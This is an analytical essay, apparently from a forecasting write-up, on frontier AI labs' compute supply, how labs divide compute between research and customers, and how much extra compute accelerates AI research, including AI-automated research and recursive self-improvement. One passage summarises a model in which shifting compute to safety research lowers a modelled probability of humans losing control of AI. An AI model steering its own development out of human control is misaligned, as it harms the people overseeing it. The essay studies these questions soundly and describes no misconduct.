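In November 2025, CoreWeave had about 850 megawatts of active power, less than half of the 1.9 gigawatts OpenAI used at the end of that year. CoreWeave could not have replaced OpenAI's entire supply, even though the 2.9 gigawatts it reported under contract exceeded OpenAI's use by a gigawatt.

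Backlog, the value of deals a provider has signed but not yet billed (Fortune, 2026), causes a similar mistake. In the third quarter of 2026, CoreWeave's revenue was running at about $14.6 billion a year, and its backlog was $132.5 billion. Even if every current contract had just started and had five years to run, machines already in use would account for only about $73 billion of that backlog. The rest, over two-fifths, must be for capacity that wasn't yet earning revenue.

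Capacity that one company rents from another is easy to count twice. Suppose CoreWeave owns 100,000 H100e, Microsoft rents them and OpenAI uses them. An analyst who adds up all three companies' capacity gets 300,000. The simplest solution is to count capacity only by owner or only by user. Epoch AI's estimates count it by user, so the chips that Google rents to Anthropic appear under Anthropic, not DeepMind.

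SpaceX's total needs the same adjustment. Its two Colossus sites had about 1.4 million H100e in mid-2026, but subtracting Colossus 1 leaves at most about 1.1 million for SpaceXAI. The chips that Google rents from SpaceX are even harder to assign to a user, because Google could use them for DeepMind or for its cloud customers, which include Anthropic.

Contract dollars need both a number of years and a price before they become chips. Meta's $14.2 billion deal with CoreWeave runs to the end of 2031, so it comes to about $2.3 billion a year. Epoch AI assumes that Meta pays about $1.34 per H100e-hour, or $11,700 a year for each H100e:

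**$2.3 billion ÷ $11,700 ≈ 196,000 H100e**

Dividing the full $14.2 billion by the yearly price would give 1.2 million, more than Meta's lab had in total at the end of 2025.

Assuming the wrong price can cause an error almost as large. Anthropic's original rent to SpaceX was $15 billion a year, which would have paid for about 1.3 million H100e at Meta's price. The 325,000 GPUs in the deal were equivalent to about half a million H100e, if those outside Colossus 1 were all Blackwell chips. On that estimate, Anthropic was paying about $3.30 per H100e-hour, two and a half times Meta's rate, for capacity it could have immediately.

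### The labs' growing share of world compute

If the world's running stock of compute tripled, as assumed earlier, the five labs' share of it rose from about 28 per cent at the end of 2024 to 38 per cent a year later. The share can't keep rising at that rate for long.

Epoch AI illustrates this with OpenAI and Anthropic alone, which together had 15 to 20 per cent of the world's running compute at the end of 2025. Suppose they start at 20 per cent and quadruple their compute every year, as OpenAI did in 2024 and 2025, while the world's total triples. They grow a third faster than the world, so after t years

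**their share = 20% × (4/3)^t**

Their share doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80 per cent within five. If the combined share of all five labs grew that fast from 38 per cent, it would reach 100 per cent in a little over three years, around the start of 2029.

This is an extrapolation from two unusual years, and Epoch AI calls it naive. Some more recent figures support it and others don't. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Anthropic's compute is growing more slowly than its spending if much of the money goes on expensive short-term leases, and faster if new chips are much better value. Supply has also grown quickly. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100e of the TPUs it makes with Google, double the previous quarter and more than OpenAI's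 entire fleet at the end of 2025.

Still, frontier labs seem to be using a growing share of the world's AI compute, which makes them more dependent on total supply. In 2025 most compute wasn't used for frontier work, so a lab with enough money could get more by outbidding other users, even if world supply grew no faster. Once labs use most of the total, few other users will be left to outbid, and a lab will be able to grow faster than world supply only by taking compute from other labs. Epoch AI estimates that continuing to quadruple compute each year from that point would require more than doubling the world's capital spending on AI annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It doubts that this is possible unless AI greatly speeds up economic growth. Labs could still make progress if their compute grew more slowly, since chips would keep improving and existing machines would keep running.

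Specialised providers' additional capacity should therefore matter more to labs over time, and the providers' choice of customers should matter less. If the whole sector's additional share is 0.34 (the late-2026 estimate), f is 0.5 and f₀ is 0.44, every 100,000 H100e that the sector runs gives labs about 21,000 H100e more than they would otherwise have had. If labs used all the compute in the world, f and f₀ would both be one, and the gain would be 34,000. The additional share might have changed a lot by then, though, because bigger lab contracts would give hyperscalers and chipmakers more reason to build the same capacity themselves.

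## How labs divide compute between research and customers

In the late-2026 example, frontier labs have about 21,000 more H100e for every 100,000 that specialised providers run. Those chips speed up research only if labs use them for it. A lab that uses them all to serve customers can sell more of its current model, but its next model arrives no sooner, at least until the lab invests the extra income. The share of the extra chips used for research, r, is hard to observe because labs' disclosures cover their whole fleets.

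### What OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed

In 2024 OpenAI spent about three-quarters of its compute budget on research, including model training. Epoch AI relies on press reports that put the year's spending at $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute, with the research compute cost spread over several years of accounts. Training and research compute together make up 69 per cent of that total. The share rises to 74 per cent using Epoch AI's own estimate of about $5 billion for all research and development.

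By 2025 the split between research and customers was roughly even, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's fleet grew about four and a half times during that year, so its research compute roughly tripled even though research's share of the fleet fell.

Anthropic seems to have moved the other way. Press reports suggest that it spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, figures that Epoch AI derived partly from the company's reported profit margin. Anthropic's 2026 securities filing provides a check on these figures. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Li Gan, 2026) uses the filing's accounts to calculate that serving paying customers took at most 38 per cent of compute spending in 2025 and 27 per cent in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) similarly puts customers' share of the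 $8.9 billion bill for that half-year at under a third.

| Lab and period | Share of compute | What the share includes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 69–74% | research and training |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about 50% | research and training |
| Anthropic, 2025 | about 60% | research and training |
| Anthropic, 2025 | at least 62% | everything except paying customers |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least 73% | everything except paying customers |

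The last two rows include free users and the staff's own use of Anthropic's models as well as research. Most of the figures are shares of spending. If a lab serves customers on its cheaper chips, customers get a larger share of its computing capacity than of its spending.

Experiments use most of the research compute at OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that the much smaller Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI also spend far more on experiments than on final training runs. This makes rented capacity more useful to researchers, because many experiments need far fewer chips than a large training run and can run on a modest rented cluster.

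### Average and marginal shares

Suppose a lab has 100,000 H100e, half for research and half for customers. Demand then jumps, and serving everyone would take 70,000. The lab can either limit customers' usage or take 20,000 H100e from research. It then rents another 10,000 from a specialised provider. The table shows what happens in each case, in thousands of H100e.

| | Research before | Customers before | Research after | Customers after | Research share of the extra chips |
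|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab limits customers' usage | 50 | 50 | 50 | 60 | 0 |
| Lab takes chips from research | 30 | 70 | 40 | 70 | 1 |

The lab that protected its researchers' compute puts every new chip into inference, because 20,000 H100e of demand is still unmet. The other lab gives every new chip back to research. Research's average share of compute afterwards is still higher at the first lab, at 45 per cent, than at the second, at 36 per cent. The average alone would therefore suggest that the wrong lab had given its new chips to research.

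The value of r also depends on how much compute the provider adds. If the provider supplied 30,000 H100e instead, the lab that limited usage would need 20,000 to clear its queue and could give the other 10,000 to research, so r would be a third.

Changes over time give a rough idea of where labs' extra compute has gone. OpenAI spent about $6.8 billion on compute in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. If research took $5 billion in the first year and half of the total in the second, it got about a third of the increase. The same calculation with Epoch AI's chip estimates gives 43 per cent. (The chip figures are for the end of each year and the shares are for the whole year, so this is only approximate.)

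The estimate for Anthropic is very different. Its compute spending rose from an average of about $3.4 billion per half-year in 2025 to $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026. If Gan's ceilings were the actual shares, only about a fifth of the increase went to serving paying customers, and the rest went to research, internal use and free users.

Neither calculation measures r directly, because r is the share of one additional chip that would go to research if demand stayed fixed. Demand was growing at the time, and OpenAI might have put more or less compute into inference if it had bought fewer chips. Still, the figures make it hard to defend an r very close to zero or one over a whole year.

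### What labs rationed in 2026

Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that even record capital spending wasn't buying enough compute to meet demand. By June, demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Anthropic's customers ran into usage limits that spring, but paying customers accounted for at most 27 per cent of its compute spending in the same half-year. Anthropic evidently didn't give up its research compute to serve everyone who wanted to use its models.

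Outsiders see only part of the rationing, though. A lab has to tell customers about a usage limit, but it can postpone a launch or cut its researchers' allocations without announcing it. So Anthropic's researchers may well have been short of compute too. The spending figures show only that, after any such cuts, customers still got less than half of the total.

Anthropic told investors in its filing that research and customers draw on "a single, fungible pool" of compute, as Gan notes. If that were literally true, Anthropic could have lifted the limits at any time by moving machines from research to customers. It presumably thought those machines were at least as valuable in research. On this view, an extra chip would not necessarily go to customers just because some are waiting, since the lab was already choosing to make them wait.

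But the SpaceX deal came with higher limits for customers, so they got some of that capacity. One explanation is that labs can't reassign chips as easily over a few weeks as over a year. A lab can't easily interrupt a training run that occupies thousands of chips, but it can give new chips to customers as soon as they arrive. Once the run ends, the lab can reallocate all its chips. If so, the research share of new capacity would start low and then rise.

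Customers' share of Anthropic's compute probably rose somewhat after June, since the company says it buys short-term compute during periods of high demand, and about half of the third quarter's compute came on short-term terms. The quarter's accounts don't show how much the share rose. Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* that compute costs increased from 48 to 58 per cent of Anthropic's revenue. That could mean more research, but short-term compute is expensive, and buying it would raise the percentage even if the division between research and customers hadn't changed. Sacra also cautions that the ratio of revenue to compute includes spending on much more than customers' requests.

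### How serving customers pays for later research

A chip that serves customers today can speed up research later, because their payments help buy more chips. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). It spent at most $2.4 billion on compute for paying customers, so each dollar of that compute brought in more than six dollars of revenue.

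The next dollar spent on inference would probably bring in less. Many of the people who hit usage limits pay a flat monthly fee, so raising their limits earns nothing extra unless it keeps them from cancelling. Suppose, then, that an additional $1 billion of inference brings in $3 billion. If the lab spends a third of this on new compute and gives half of the new compute to research, researchers get $500 million worth, half as much as if they had received the original chips. They also get it later, often by a year or two if the lab needs a new data centre.

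Anthropic had plenty of money in 2026. Sacra reports that its operations generated $6.6 billion of cash in the first nine months, after using $2 billion a year earlier. The company raised $65 billion in May, partly to "expand compute to meet growing demand" (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that by October it had $131 billion on hand out of $141 billion raised in total. A few hundred million dollars of extra revenue would hardly have changed what it could buy that year. That much might make a difference later, because Anthropic expected to pay $69.8 billion on its commitments in the twelve months to September 2027 alone, as Cape Fear Advisors note.

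Investors also care about customers. In April Axios, citing Bloomberg, linked weaker demand for OpenAI's shares to its heavy spending on compute, while Anthropic had a reputation for disciplined spending. A lab that turned away customers to run more experiments might therefore find it harder to raise its next round of funding.

This route is weaker for the frontier labs as a group than for a single lab. When chips are scarce, Anthropic's extra revenue mostly lets it outbid other buyers, some of which are also frontier labs.

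### When AI agents do the research

Estimators can no longer treat all inference as work for customers, because labs now run their own models as agents that write code, start experiments and analyse the results. The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, according to *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026). That averages $100 an hour over 24 hours, enough to rent more than 30 H100s at the late-November price, though the computing cost is lower because list prices include OpenAI's margin.

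If OpenAI had 2,000 such researchers (a made-up number) and each used $2,400 a day on 250 days a year, the total would be $1.2 billion a year, or about 2 per cent of the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. But Epoch AI found in October that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents, valued at list prices, had been doubling roughly every month. Three more doublings would bring the hypothetical total to $9.6 billion, or 19 per cent. Growth can't continue at that rate for long, because the agents would soon need all of OpenAI's compute.

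*Compute Forecast*, an older projection from AI 2027, estimates that in 2027 the leading lab will use 35 per cent of its compute for experiments, 20 per cent for generating training data and only 5 to 10 per cent for running AIs that do research. If those proportions are about right, these AIs will change research mainly by making better use of the compute for experiments.

Labs have reasons to give agents more compute. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as saying that AI-driven AI research is the core of its business plan and that the company would lose to rivals without it. Rijo reported that Anthropic warned in early November that it might "imminently" meet its safety policy's definition of dramatic acceleration by AI. A week later, in a further amendment to its securities filing, Anthropic said that it had met the definition, based on what it expected from future models.

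For the estimate, r should count chips by who uses their output. A chip running an agent that debugs a training run counts as research, even though it is performing inference. Because researchers now use inference in this way, they can benefit from the chips that suit it best, such as the H200 with its larger memory, and they compete with customers for those chips more directly than before.

### Gan's model of a lab's compute

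Gan models a lab that divides its compute among capability research, which makes models stronger, safety research, and customers. With x for the capability research share, K for the lab's total compute and F for how capable its best model is, research advances at

**speed = φ(F) × (x × K)^ε**

where φ(F) is how productive research is with the help of the current model. The exponent ε is the research elasticity, which Gan sets at 0.5. In the main scenario, capability research gets 50 per cent of compute, safety 5 per cent and customers 45 per cent. Total compute doubles every six months, and the lab takes 18 months to get from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive work.

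Growth in total compute shortens the delay caused by cutting the research share. If the lab halves its research share, x, research at any given date and level of capability runs at 71 per cent of its former speed (1/√2). The lab would finish 7.5 months late if its compute stayed constant, but only 4.1 months late if its compute doubled every six months, because it would have more machines for the later stages. A companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), considers a lab that starts a year late. The lab's compute has quadrupled by then, so it can repeat the original research path with an eighth of its compute instead of half. OpenAI's falling research share in 2025 therefore does not show that its research slowed down.

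Gan's main question is where extra compute for safety should come from. A regulator wants to reduce the chance that humans lose control of AI, but may reduce customers' service by no more than 11.5 per cent over the 18 months. Taking chips from customers leaves research on schedule, while taking them from capability research delays both better models and the day when the lab finishes and can turn its research machines over to customers. If customers could use all those machines at once, then in the main scenario taking chips from customers reduces their total service less than taking them from research. With a constant division of compute, safety's share rises to 14.8 per cent and customers' share falls to 35.2 per cent. The probability of losing control falls from 75 to 58 per cent, or to about 51 per cent if the lab does more of the safety work early.

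These probabilities come from one worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they illustrate the model rather than estimate the actual danger. Which use should give up compute also depends on the starting division. When capability research already has more than about 64 per cent of compute, each percentage point taken from it causes less delay, so it becomes the better place to take compute from. Based on its 2026 accounts, Anthropic is above that share, unless free users and internal use take up much of the 73 per cent.

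We can't use the model directly to predict where a lab would put a new chip, because a regulator sets the shares, the lab has no aims of its own, and compute grows at a fixed rate however much customers pay. As a benchmark, suppose instead that the lab chooses how to divide compute between research and customers, and that the value it gets from each rises with the square root of the compute allocated to it. The lab would then divide new chips in the same proportions as its existing ones, so r would equal the average share. If the value of serving customers rose only with the fourth root, a lab that started with an even division would give research 60 per cent of the new chips.

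Gan cites estimates that a 1 per cent price cut raises token use by only slightly more than 1 per cent in the short run, which is some evidence that extra tokens quickly lose value. But during a surge in demand like that of early 2026, a lab would favour customers over research.

For capacity that runs for several years, an r of 0.5 seems reasonable. The range is from about 0.3, based on OpenAI's increase in 2025 measured in dollars, to 0.8, based on Anthropic's increase in early 2026 if hardly any of it went to free users. In the first few months after a data centre opens, while customers are still waiting for compute, r could be close to zero.

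## How much faster research goes with more compute

If specialised providers leave the labs with 10 per cent more research compute than they would otherwise have had, researchers can run more experiments and train somewhat larger models. Labs' compute grows so quickly that they would have had the extra 10 per cent within weeks anyway. The providers therefore bring the next milestone forward by roughly those few weeks, rather than by 10 per cent of the time needed to reach it.

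### Converting a percentage into months

The simplest rule assumes that a lab reaches each milestone when its research compute reaches a certain level. If this compute grows G-fold a year and a provider raises it by a proportion g, the lab gets to every level early, by the time that ordinary growth would take to multiply its compute by 1 + g:

**months gained = 12 × ln(1 + g) ÷ ln(G)**

OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled each year in 2024 and 2025. With G = 4 and g = 10 per cent, the gain is 12 × 0.0953 ÷ 1.386, or about 0.8 months (about 25 days).

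| Rise in research compute | Compute doubles each year | Triples | Quadruples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.17 months | 0.11 months | 0.09 months |
| 10% | 1.65 months | 1.04 months | 0.82 months |
| 50% | 7.0 months | 4.4 months | 3.5 months |

The same percentage increase in compute equals twice as many months of growth for a lab whose compute doubles each year as for one whose compute quadruples. Extra capacity will therefore matter more if long building times slow the growth of labs' compute later in the decade.

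A one-off rise gives a one-off gain. If the lab stays 10 per cent above the path it would otherwise have followed, its next model arrives 25 days early, and so does the one it releases five years later. If the provider instead adds a fixed number of chips, which matter less as the lab grows, the gain falls to less than a week after a year. (Discoveries that researchers made with the extra chips in the meantime would add a little.)

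A lasting rise in the growth rate of research compute saves a lab less time at first than a one-off 10 per cent increase in compute, but the saving grows each year. If compute grows 4.2-fold a year instead of fourfold, a milestone that was one year away comes 0.4 months early, and one that was five years away comes two months early. The saving matches that of the one-off increase after about two years. A single data centre can provide only a one-off increase.

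The rule also assumes that all progress comes from growth in research compute. If that growth accounts for only a share s of progress, the number of months gained is multiplied by s, because other sources of progress would have taken the lab part of the way without extra chips. If s is one half, a 10 per cent rise in research compute gains the lab 0.41 months.

### Compute growth and the length of tasks

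Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, argue on theoretical grounds for something very close to the simple rule. They measure progress by how long a skilled person would take to do the software tasks that an AI completes in half of its attempts. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, devised this measure and found that it doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

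Their model has two equations. In the first, task length Y depends on the compute C in the training run multiplied by A, the efficiency of the algorithms:

**Y = F(A × C)**

Doubling A is as good as doubling the compute. The second equation describes how fast algorithms improve:

**improvement in A per year ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ**

Here E is the compute researchers use for experiments, λ measures how much extra experiments help, and a positive β means each further percentage improvement is harder to find.

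Dividing the second equation by A gives the percentage growth of A, which is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. This stays constant only if E^λ and A^β grow equally fast, so the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If labs divide research compute between experiments and training in steady proportions, A × C also grows at a fixed multiple of the growth rate of total research compute. Both task length and research compute grew at steady exponential rates over the period. In this model, that can happen only if, under F, 1 per cent more effective compute always lengthens tasks by the same percentage. The growth rate of task length is then proportional to that of research compute, so halving the growth rate of research compute also halves the growth rate of task length.

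For OpenAI, research compute and the length of tasks that AI systems can complete grew at nearly the same rate between 2018 and 2025. Ten per cent more research compute should therefore eventually let these systems complete tasks about 10 per cent longer, which is just under a month of progress when task length doubles every seven months. The simple rule gives the same answer because it describes this model's long-run behaviour.

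A larger training run benefits from the extra chips immediately, but algorithms improve gradually as experiments succeed. If compute quadruples every year, half of the algorithmic gain arrives within about six months when λ is 1, and within a year when λ is 0.5. Labs then need more time to train and release a model that uses the discoveries.

To test the first equation, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within a family share the same algorithms, so task length should rise with training compute in a straight line on logarithmic scales, with the same slope for both families. The researchers measured Llama's task lengths directly, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred Qwen's from benchmark scores. A single slope explained 91 per cent of the variation within the families (R² = 0.91).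 The trend levelled off for the largest models, perhaps because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same amount of text, which uses compute inefficiently on a big model. Adjusting for this raised the R² to 0.95.

This is decent evidence for the first equation, though it comes from only two families. It provides almost no evidence for the second, since comparing finished models can't show whether algorithms improve because of experiments or clever researchers. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add researchers to the second equation, giving labour about two-thirds of the weight and experiments one-third, based on an estimate for OpenAI. If compute growth then halves while hiring continues as before, progress slows by about 45 per cent instead of 50. Compute growth still accounts for around 90 per cent of progress, and the 10 per cent rise is worth about 0.74 months. Compute remains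 so important partly because it goes directly into the training run, and partly because OpenAI's staff grew only 1.6-fold a year.

They also applied the model to OpenAI's own spending projections from 2025, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. In the resulting forecast, AI completes month-long tasks with 50 per cent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 per cent reliability, the delay is seven years, because more of the progress needed for this harder milestone falls in the slow years. Both delays are longer if the levelling-off in the data is real. The forecast predates the faster progress of 2026, so its dates are probably too late. But a four-year delay from slower growth is far longer than the few weeks gained from a one-off 10 per cent increase in compute.

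### A research elasticity of one half

The research elasticity is the percentage by which research speeds up when research compute rises by 1 per cent. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses the capability equation from the previous section with an elasticity of 0.5, so 10 per cent more compute makes research 4.9 per cent faster at any given level of capability. As before, compute doubles every six months and the lab takes 18 months to build an AI that outperforms top experts.

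Extra compute changes the finishing date as follows. With an elasticity of 0.5, research capacity doubles once a year, so the research accumulated by month T is proportional to 2^(T/12) − 1. Finishing in 18 months takes 2^1.5 − 1, or 1.828 units. A lab with 10 per cent more compute collects units 4.9 per cent faster, so it finishes when the original lab would have collected 1.828 ÷ 1.0488, or 1.743:

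**T = 12 × log₂(1 + 1.743) = 17.47 months**

The extra compute saves 0.53 months, or about 16 days. If it arrives only in month 12, it saves about a week.

This is less than the 0.82 months from the simple rule, although compute quadruples every year in both cases. A low elasticity makes both the provider's chips and the lab's own future chips less useful, and over a very long period these effects cancel and leave 0.82 months. Over 18 months they don't cancel completely, because the lab starts with no lead and has to build one up. The next table changes the elasticity but keeps the original 18-month period.

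| Research elasticity | Immediate speed-up from 10% more compute | Months saved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.4% | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 4.9% | 0.53 |
| 1 | 10% | 0.72 |

Nobody knows the elasticity well, but a fourfold difference in it only roughly doubles the time saved. Gan assumes 0.5 and does not estimate it. The most direct evidence would come from a lab that gave randomly chosen research teams more compute and compared their results with those of other teams, but no lab seems to have published such a trial.

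### Training compute at the frontier

Studies of finished models provide indirect evidence of how much progress comes from compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) collected data on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It used a regression to divide differences in the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, into four parts: training compute, algorithmic progress shared by all developers, each developer's own techniques, and factors specific to a single model.

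Across all the models, a tenfold increase in training compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79, enough to lift a score of 50 per cent to about 69 per cent. Compute explained only 32 per cent of the variation in scores, because the data include many small models that developers tuned in very different ways. At the frontier, it explained 80 to 90 per cent of performance. The best model in the data was at first Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30 per cent after a correction for guessing, and later OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 85 per cent, a rise of 2.5 in log-odds. Training compute added 2.9, shared algorithms 0.7 and the developer's own techniques 0.3, while GPT-4.5's relative inefficiency subtracted 1.3.

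These figures probably overstate the role of compute. GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2 and came out 19 months later, which implies growth of around 200-fold a year. No lab's compute grew that fast. Llama 2 was the early leader in these data, but OpenAI had already released GPT-4, a stronger and much larger model, so the real frontier started higher. The return to compute was also lower among the larger models from major developers, where a tenfold increase added 0.47 to the log-odds. At that rate, compute would have contributed about 1.7 of the 2.5.

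The estimate of shared algorithmic progress is more useful here. Between early 2023 and late 2024, better algorithms had the same effect as multiplying training compute by 7.5, or by about 3.5 each year. Whitfill and colleagues also get 3.5 a year using a different method, although their range is wide (roughly 2 to 37). Epoch AI has estimated that the training compute of frontier models grew four- to fivefold a year. At these rates, compute contributed a little over half of the growth in effective compute, and algorithms contributed most of the rest.

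More than half of progress may depend on research compute, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments. Mertens and colleagues count only the compute that went into each finished model, so the benefit of all the experiments before GPT-4.5 appears in their results as better algorithms. They also exclude reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, and they relied on outside estimates of compute for many of the largest models, though their main result holds without those estimates. How much experimental compute contributed to the algorithms depends on whether researchers could have found the same improvements with fewer chips.

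### Whether researchers can replace compute

Good researchers can save compute by designing experiments that need less of it, or by seeing from theory that an idea won't work and skipping the test. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily researchers and compute can replace each other. When σ is zero, research needs the two in fixed proportions, so doubling the staff achieves nothing unless compute doubles too. When σ is well above one, either can largely replace the other.

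*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates σ from how AI developers changed their mix of staff and compute as relative prices changed. The estimate depends on what counts as an experiment. As chips got cheaper relative to salaries, developers bought so much more compute per researcher that the two look like strong substitutes. But if useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the best current models, they became more expensive as models grew, and developers kept paying for them instead of hiring more people, which implies that σ is about zero. The data on wages and research compute are also patchy.

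Labs do learn a lot from small models, as their reliance on small-scale tests before a big training run shows, so a σ of zero seems too extreme. It seems equally unlikely that a lab could replace most of its chips with good judgement, because some methods work on a small model and fail on a large one. A middle value of σ = 1 is common in models of AI research, partly because the mathematics is easy. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, for example, treats software progress as proportional to

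**labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45**

In this formula, 10 per cent more research compute speeds up software progress by 4.4 per cent, close to Gan's estimate of 4.9 per cent. Neither exponent is firmly established, so the agreement mostly shows that both economists consider people and chips about equally important.

### Anthropic's faster progress in 2026

Evidence from Anthropic indicates that AI progress can speed up without faster growth in compute. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and then. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal test results, training compute and staffing data, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team was confident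 that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI's help with research, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

METR saw far better data than other outsiders have, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so the public can't check it. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the analyst treats the benchmarks, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when the data include other labs' models. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear right answers, on which AI may be improving unusually fast.

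Reasoning models are another possible cause. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that they brought a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. (A fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning problems, showed no acceleration.) But OpenAI released the first reasoning model in September 2024, so they were already available for much of METR's comparison period. They could explain part of the doubling but probably not most of it.

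The finding means that a one-off rise in compute saves less time. If research compute still quadruples every year but AI's help has doubled the pace of progress, 10 per cent more compute gives a lab the same gain in capability as before. The lab now makes that much progress in half the time, so the time saved falls from 0.82 months to 0.41. In Gan's model, doubling research productivity throughout shortens the 18-month period to 11.2 months and reduces the time saved by 10 per cent more compute from 0.53 months to 0.39.

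Tadepalli doubts that AI deserves so much of the credit. Researchers who can write and test ideas faster have more use for chips, so Anthropic had a strong incentive to expand research compute as AI's help grew. In Tadepalli's formula, doubling software progress takes about 3.5 times as much labour if research compute stays on its old path, but only twice as much if research compute also doubles. In the second case, labour gets 55 per cent of the credit. If the same split applies to METR's 80 per cent, AI's share is 44 per cent, which fits Tadepalli's conclusion that it is under half. METR's finding about training compute doesn't show whether research compute grew faster, because a lab can expand its experiments without making its training runs grow faster.

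Anthropic's accounts offer a rough test of Tadepalli's argument, which depends on a large extra surge in research compute. If the limits calculated from the company's filing are close to the true figures, its compute spending on everything except paying customers rose from about $2.1 billion per half-year in 2025 to about $6.5 billion in the first half of 2026, a growth rate of about 4.5-fold a year. Its total compute spending was already growing about fourfold a year, so research compute may have accelerated slightly, but there is no sign of that surge. The test is rough because the accounts combine spending on research and free users, and because they measure dollars at a time when chip rents were rising.

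Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI must have sped up research labour if it doubled overall progress. Part of progress comes from larger training runs, which AI did not accelerate, so algorithms must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. If labour and experimental compute matter about equally for better algorithms and only labour has accelerated, labour must have sped up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the figure to perhaps ten because months of faster discovery have used up the easier ideas.

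Anthropic's staff informally report a similar speed-up of about 12 times. People often judge such speed-ups poorly, and more objective measures are hard to interpret. In July, METR (2026) examined an eightfold rise in the amount of code that Anthropic's researchers produced. Code output alone can't distinguish between two explanations for this rise. AI may have made coding at least 23 times faster while extra code became much less valuable, so researchers spent their time on other bottlenecks. Or AI may have sped up coding far less, with each extra piece of code remaining worth writing.

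If making researchers ten times as productive only doubles overall progress, as Cotra's numbers imply, much of the remaining constraint must lie in the inputs that AI has not multiplied, and compute is the largest of those. However, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell how close research compute came to being one.

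### When AI supplies the labour

AI systems that do research could make extra chips more or less valuable. Suppose a lab comes up with 100 ideas a month and has enough compute to test 50. If AI raises the number of ideas to 1,000, many more ideas will be waiting for compute, and each extra chip will have better uses. But if AI can predict which ideas will fail, the lab may need to test only 20, and extra chips will matter less.

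The elasticity of substitution determines which effect is stronger. In the table, labour and compute start equally important, and AI then makes labour ten times as productive while compute stays the same.

| σ | Research speed afterwards | Effect of 10% more compute before AI | Effect afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times as fast | +4.8% | +9.0% |
| 1 | 3.2 times as fast | +4.9% | +4.9% |
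| 2 | 4.3 times as fast | +4.9% | +2.4% |

If people and chips substitute poorly for each other, ten times as much labour less than doubles the speed of research, and almost all further progress has to come from compute. If they substitute easily, research speeds up much more, and adding 10 per cent more compute then gives half the percentage gain it gave before the labour increase. The extra chips still produce about twice as much research as they did before, because the lab is much more productive. They save less time, though, because the lab is also faster without them.

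AI systems that do research also need chips to run on, which the table leaves out. A lab can use part of its extra compute to run more of these systems and the rest for their experiments. With σ at 1, adding 10 per cent more compute for experiments alone speeds up research by 4.9 per cent, whereas adding 10 per cent to both uses speeds it up by 10 per cent. This doubles the research elasticity from 0.5 to 1 and, in Gan's 18-month example, raises the time saved from 0.53 to 0.72 months.

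That only works if AI can do every research task. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of tasks that all have to get done, some of which only humans can do. More chips, or more efficient ones, let the lab do more of the tasks that AI has mastered, but the other tasks still have to wait for humans. A more capable model shortens that wait by taking over some of the humans' tasks. Extra compute could therefore become less valuable while labs wait for people, then more valuable again when a new model takes over more of their work.

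If AI contributed enough to research, progress could keep accelerating without any growth in compute or staff. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates how far away that is. Better algorithms produce a more capable AI, which helps to find still better algorithms, but each improvement is harder to find than the last. In the paper's calibration, AI's help outweighs the growing difficulty if one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, raises research productivity by at least 15 per cent. The paper estimates that the actual increase has been about 9 per cent per point since coding agents appeared, and is rising.

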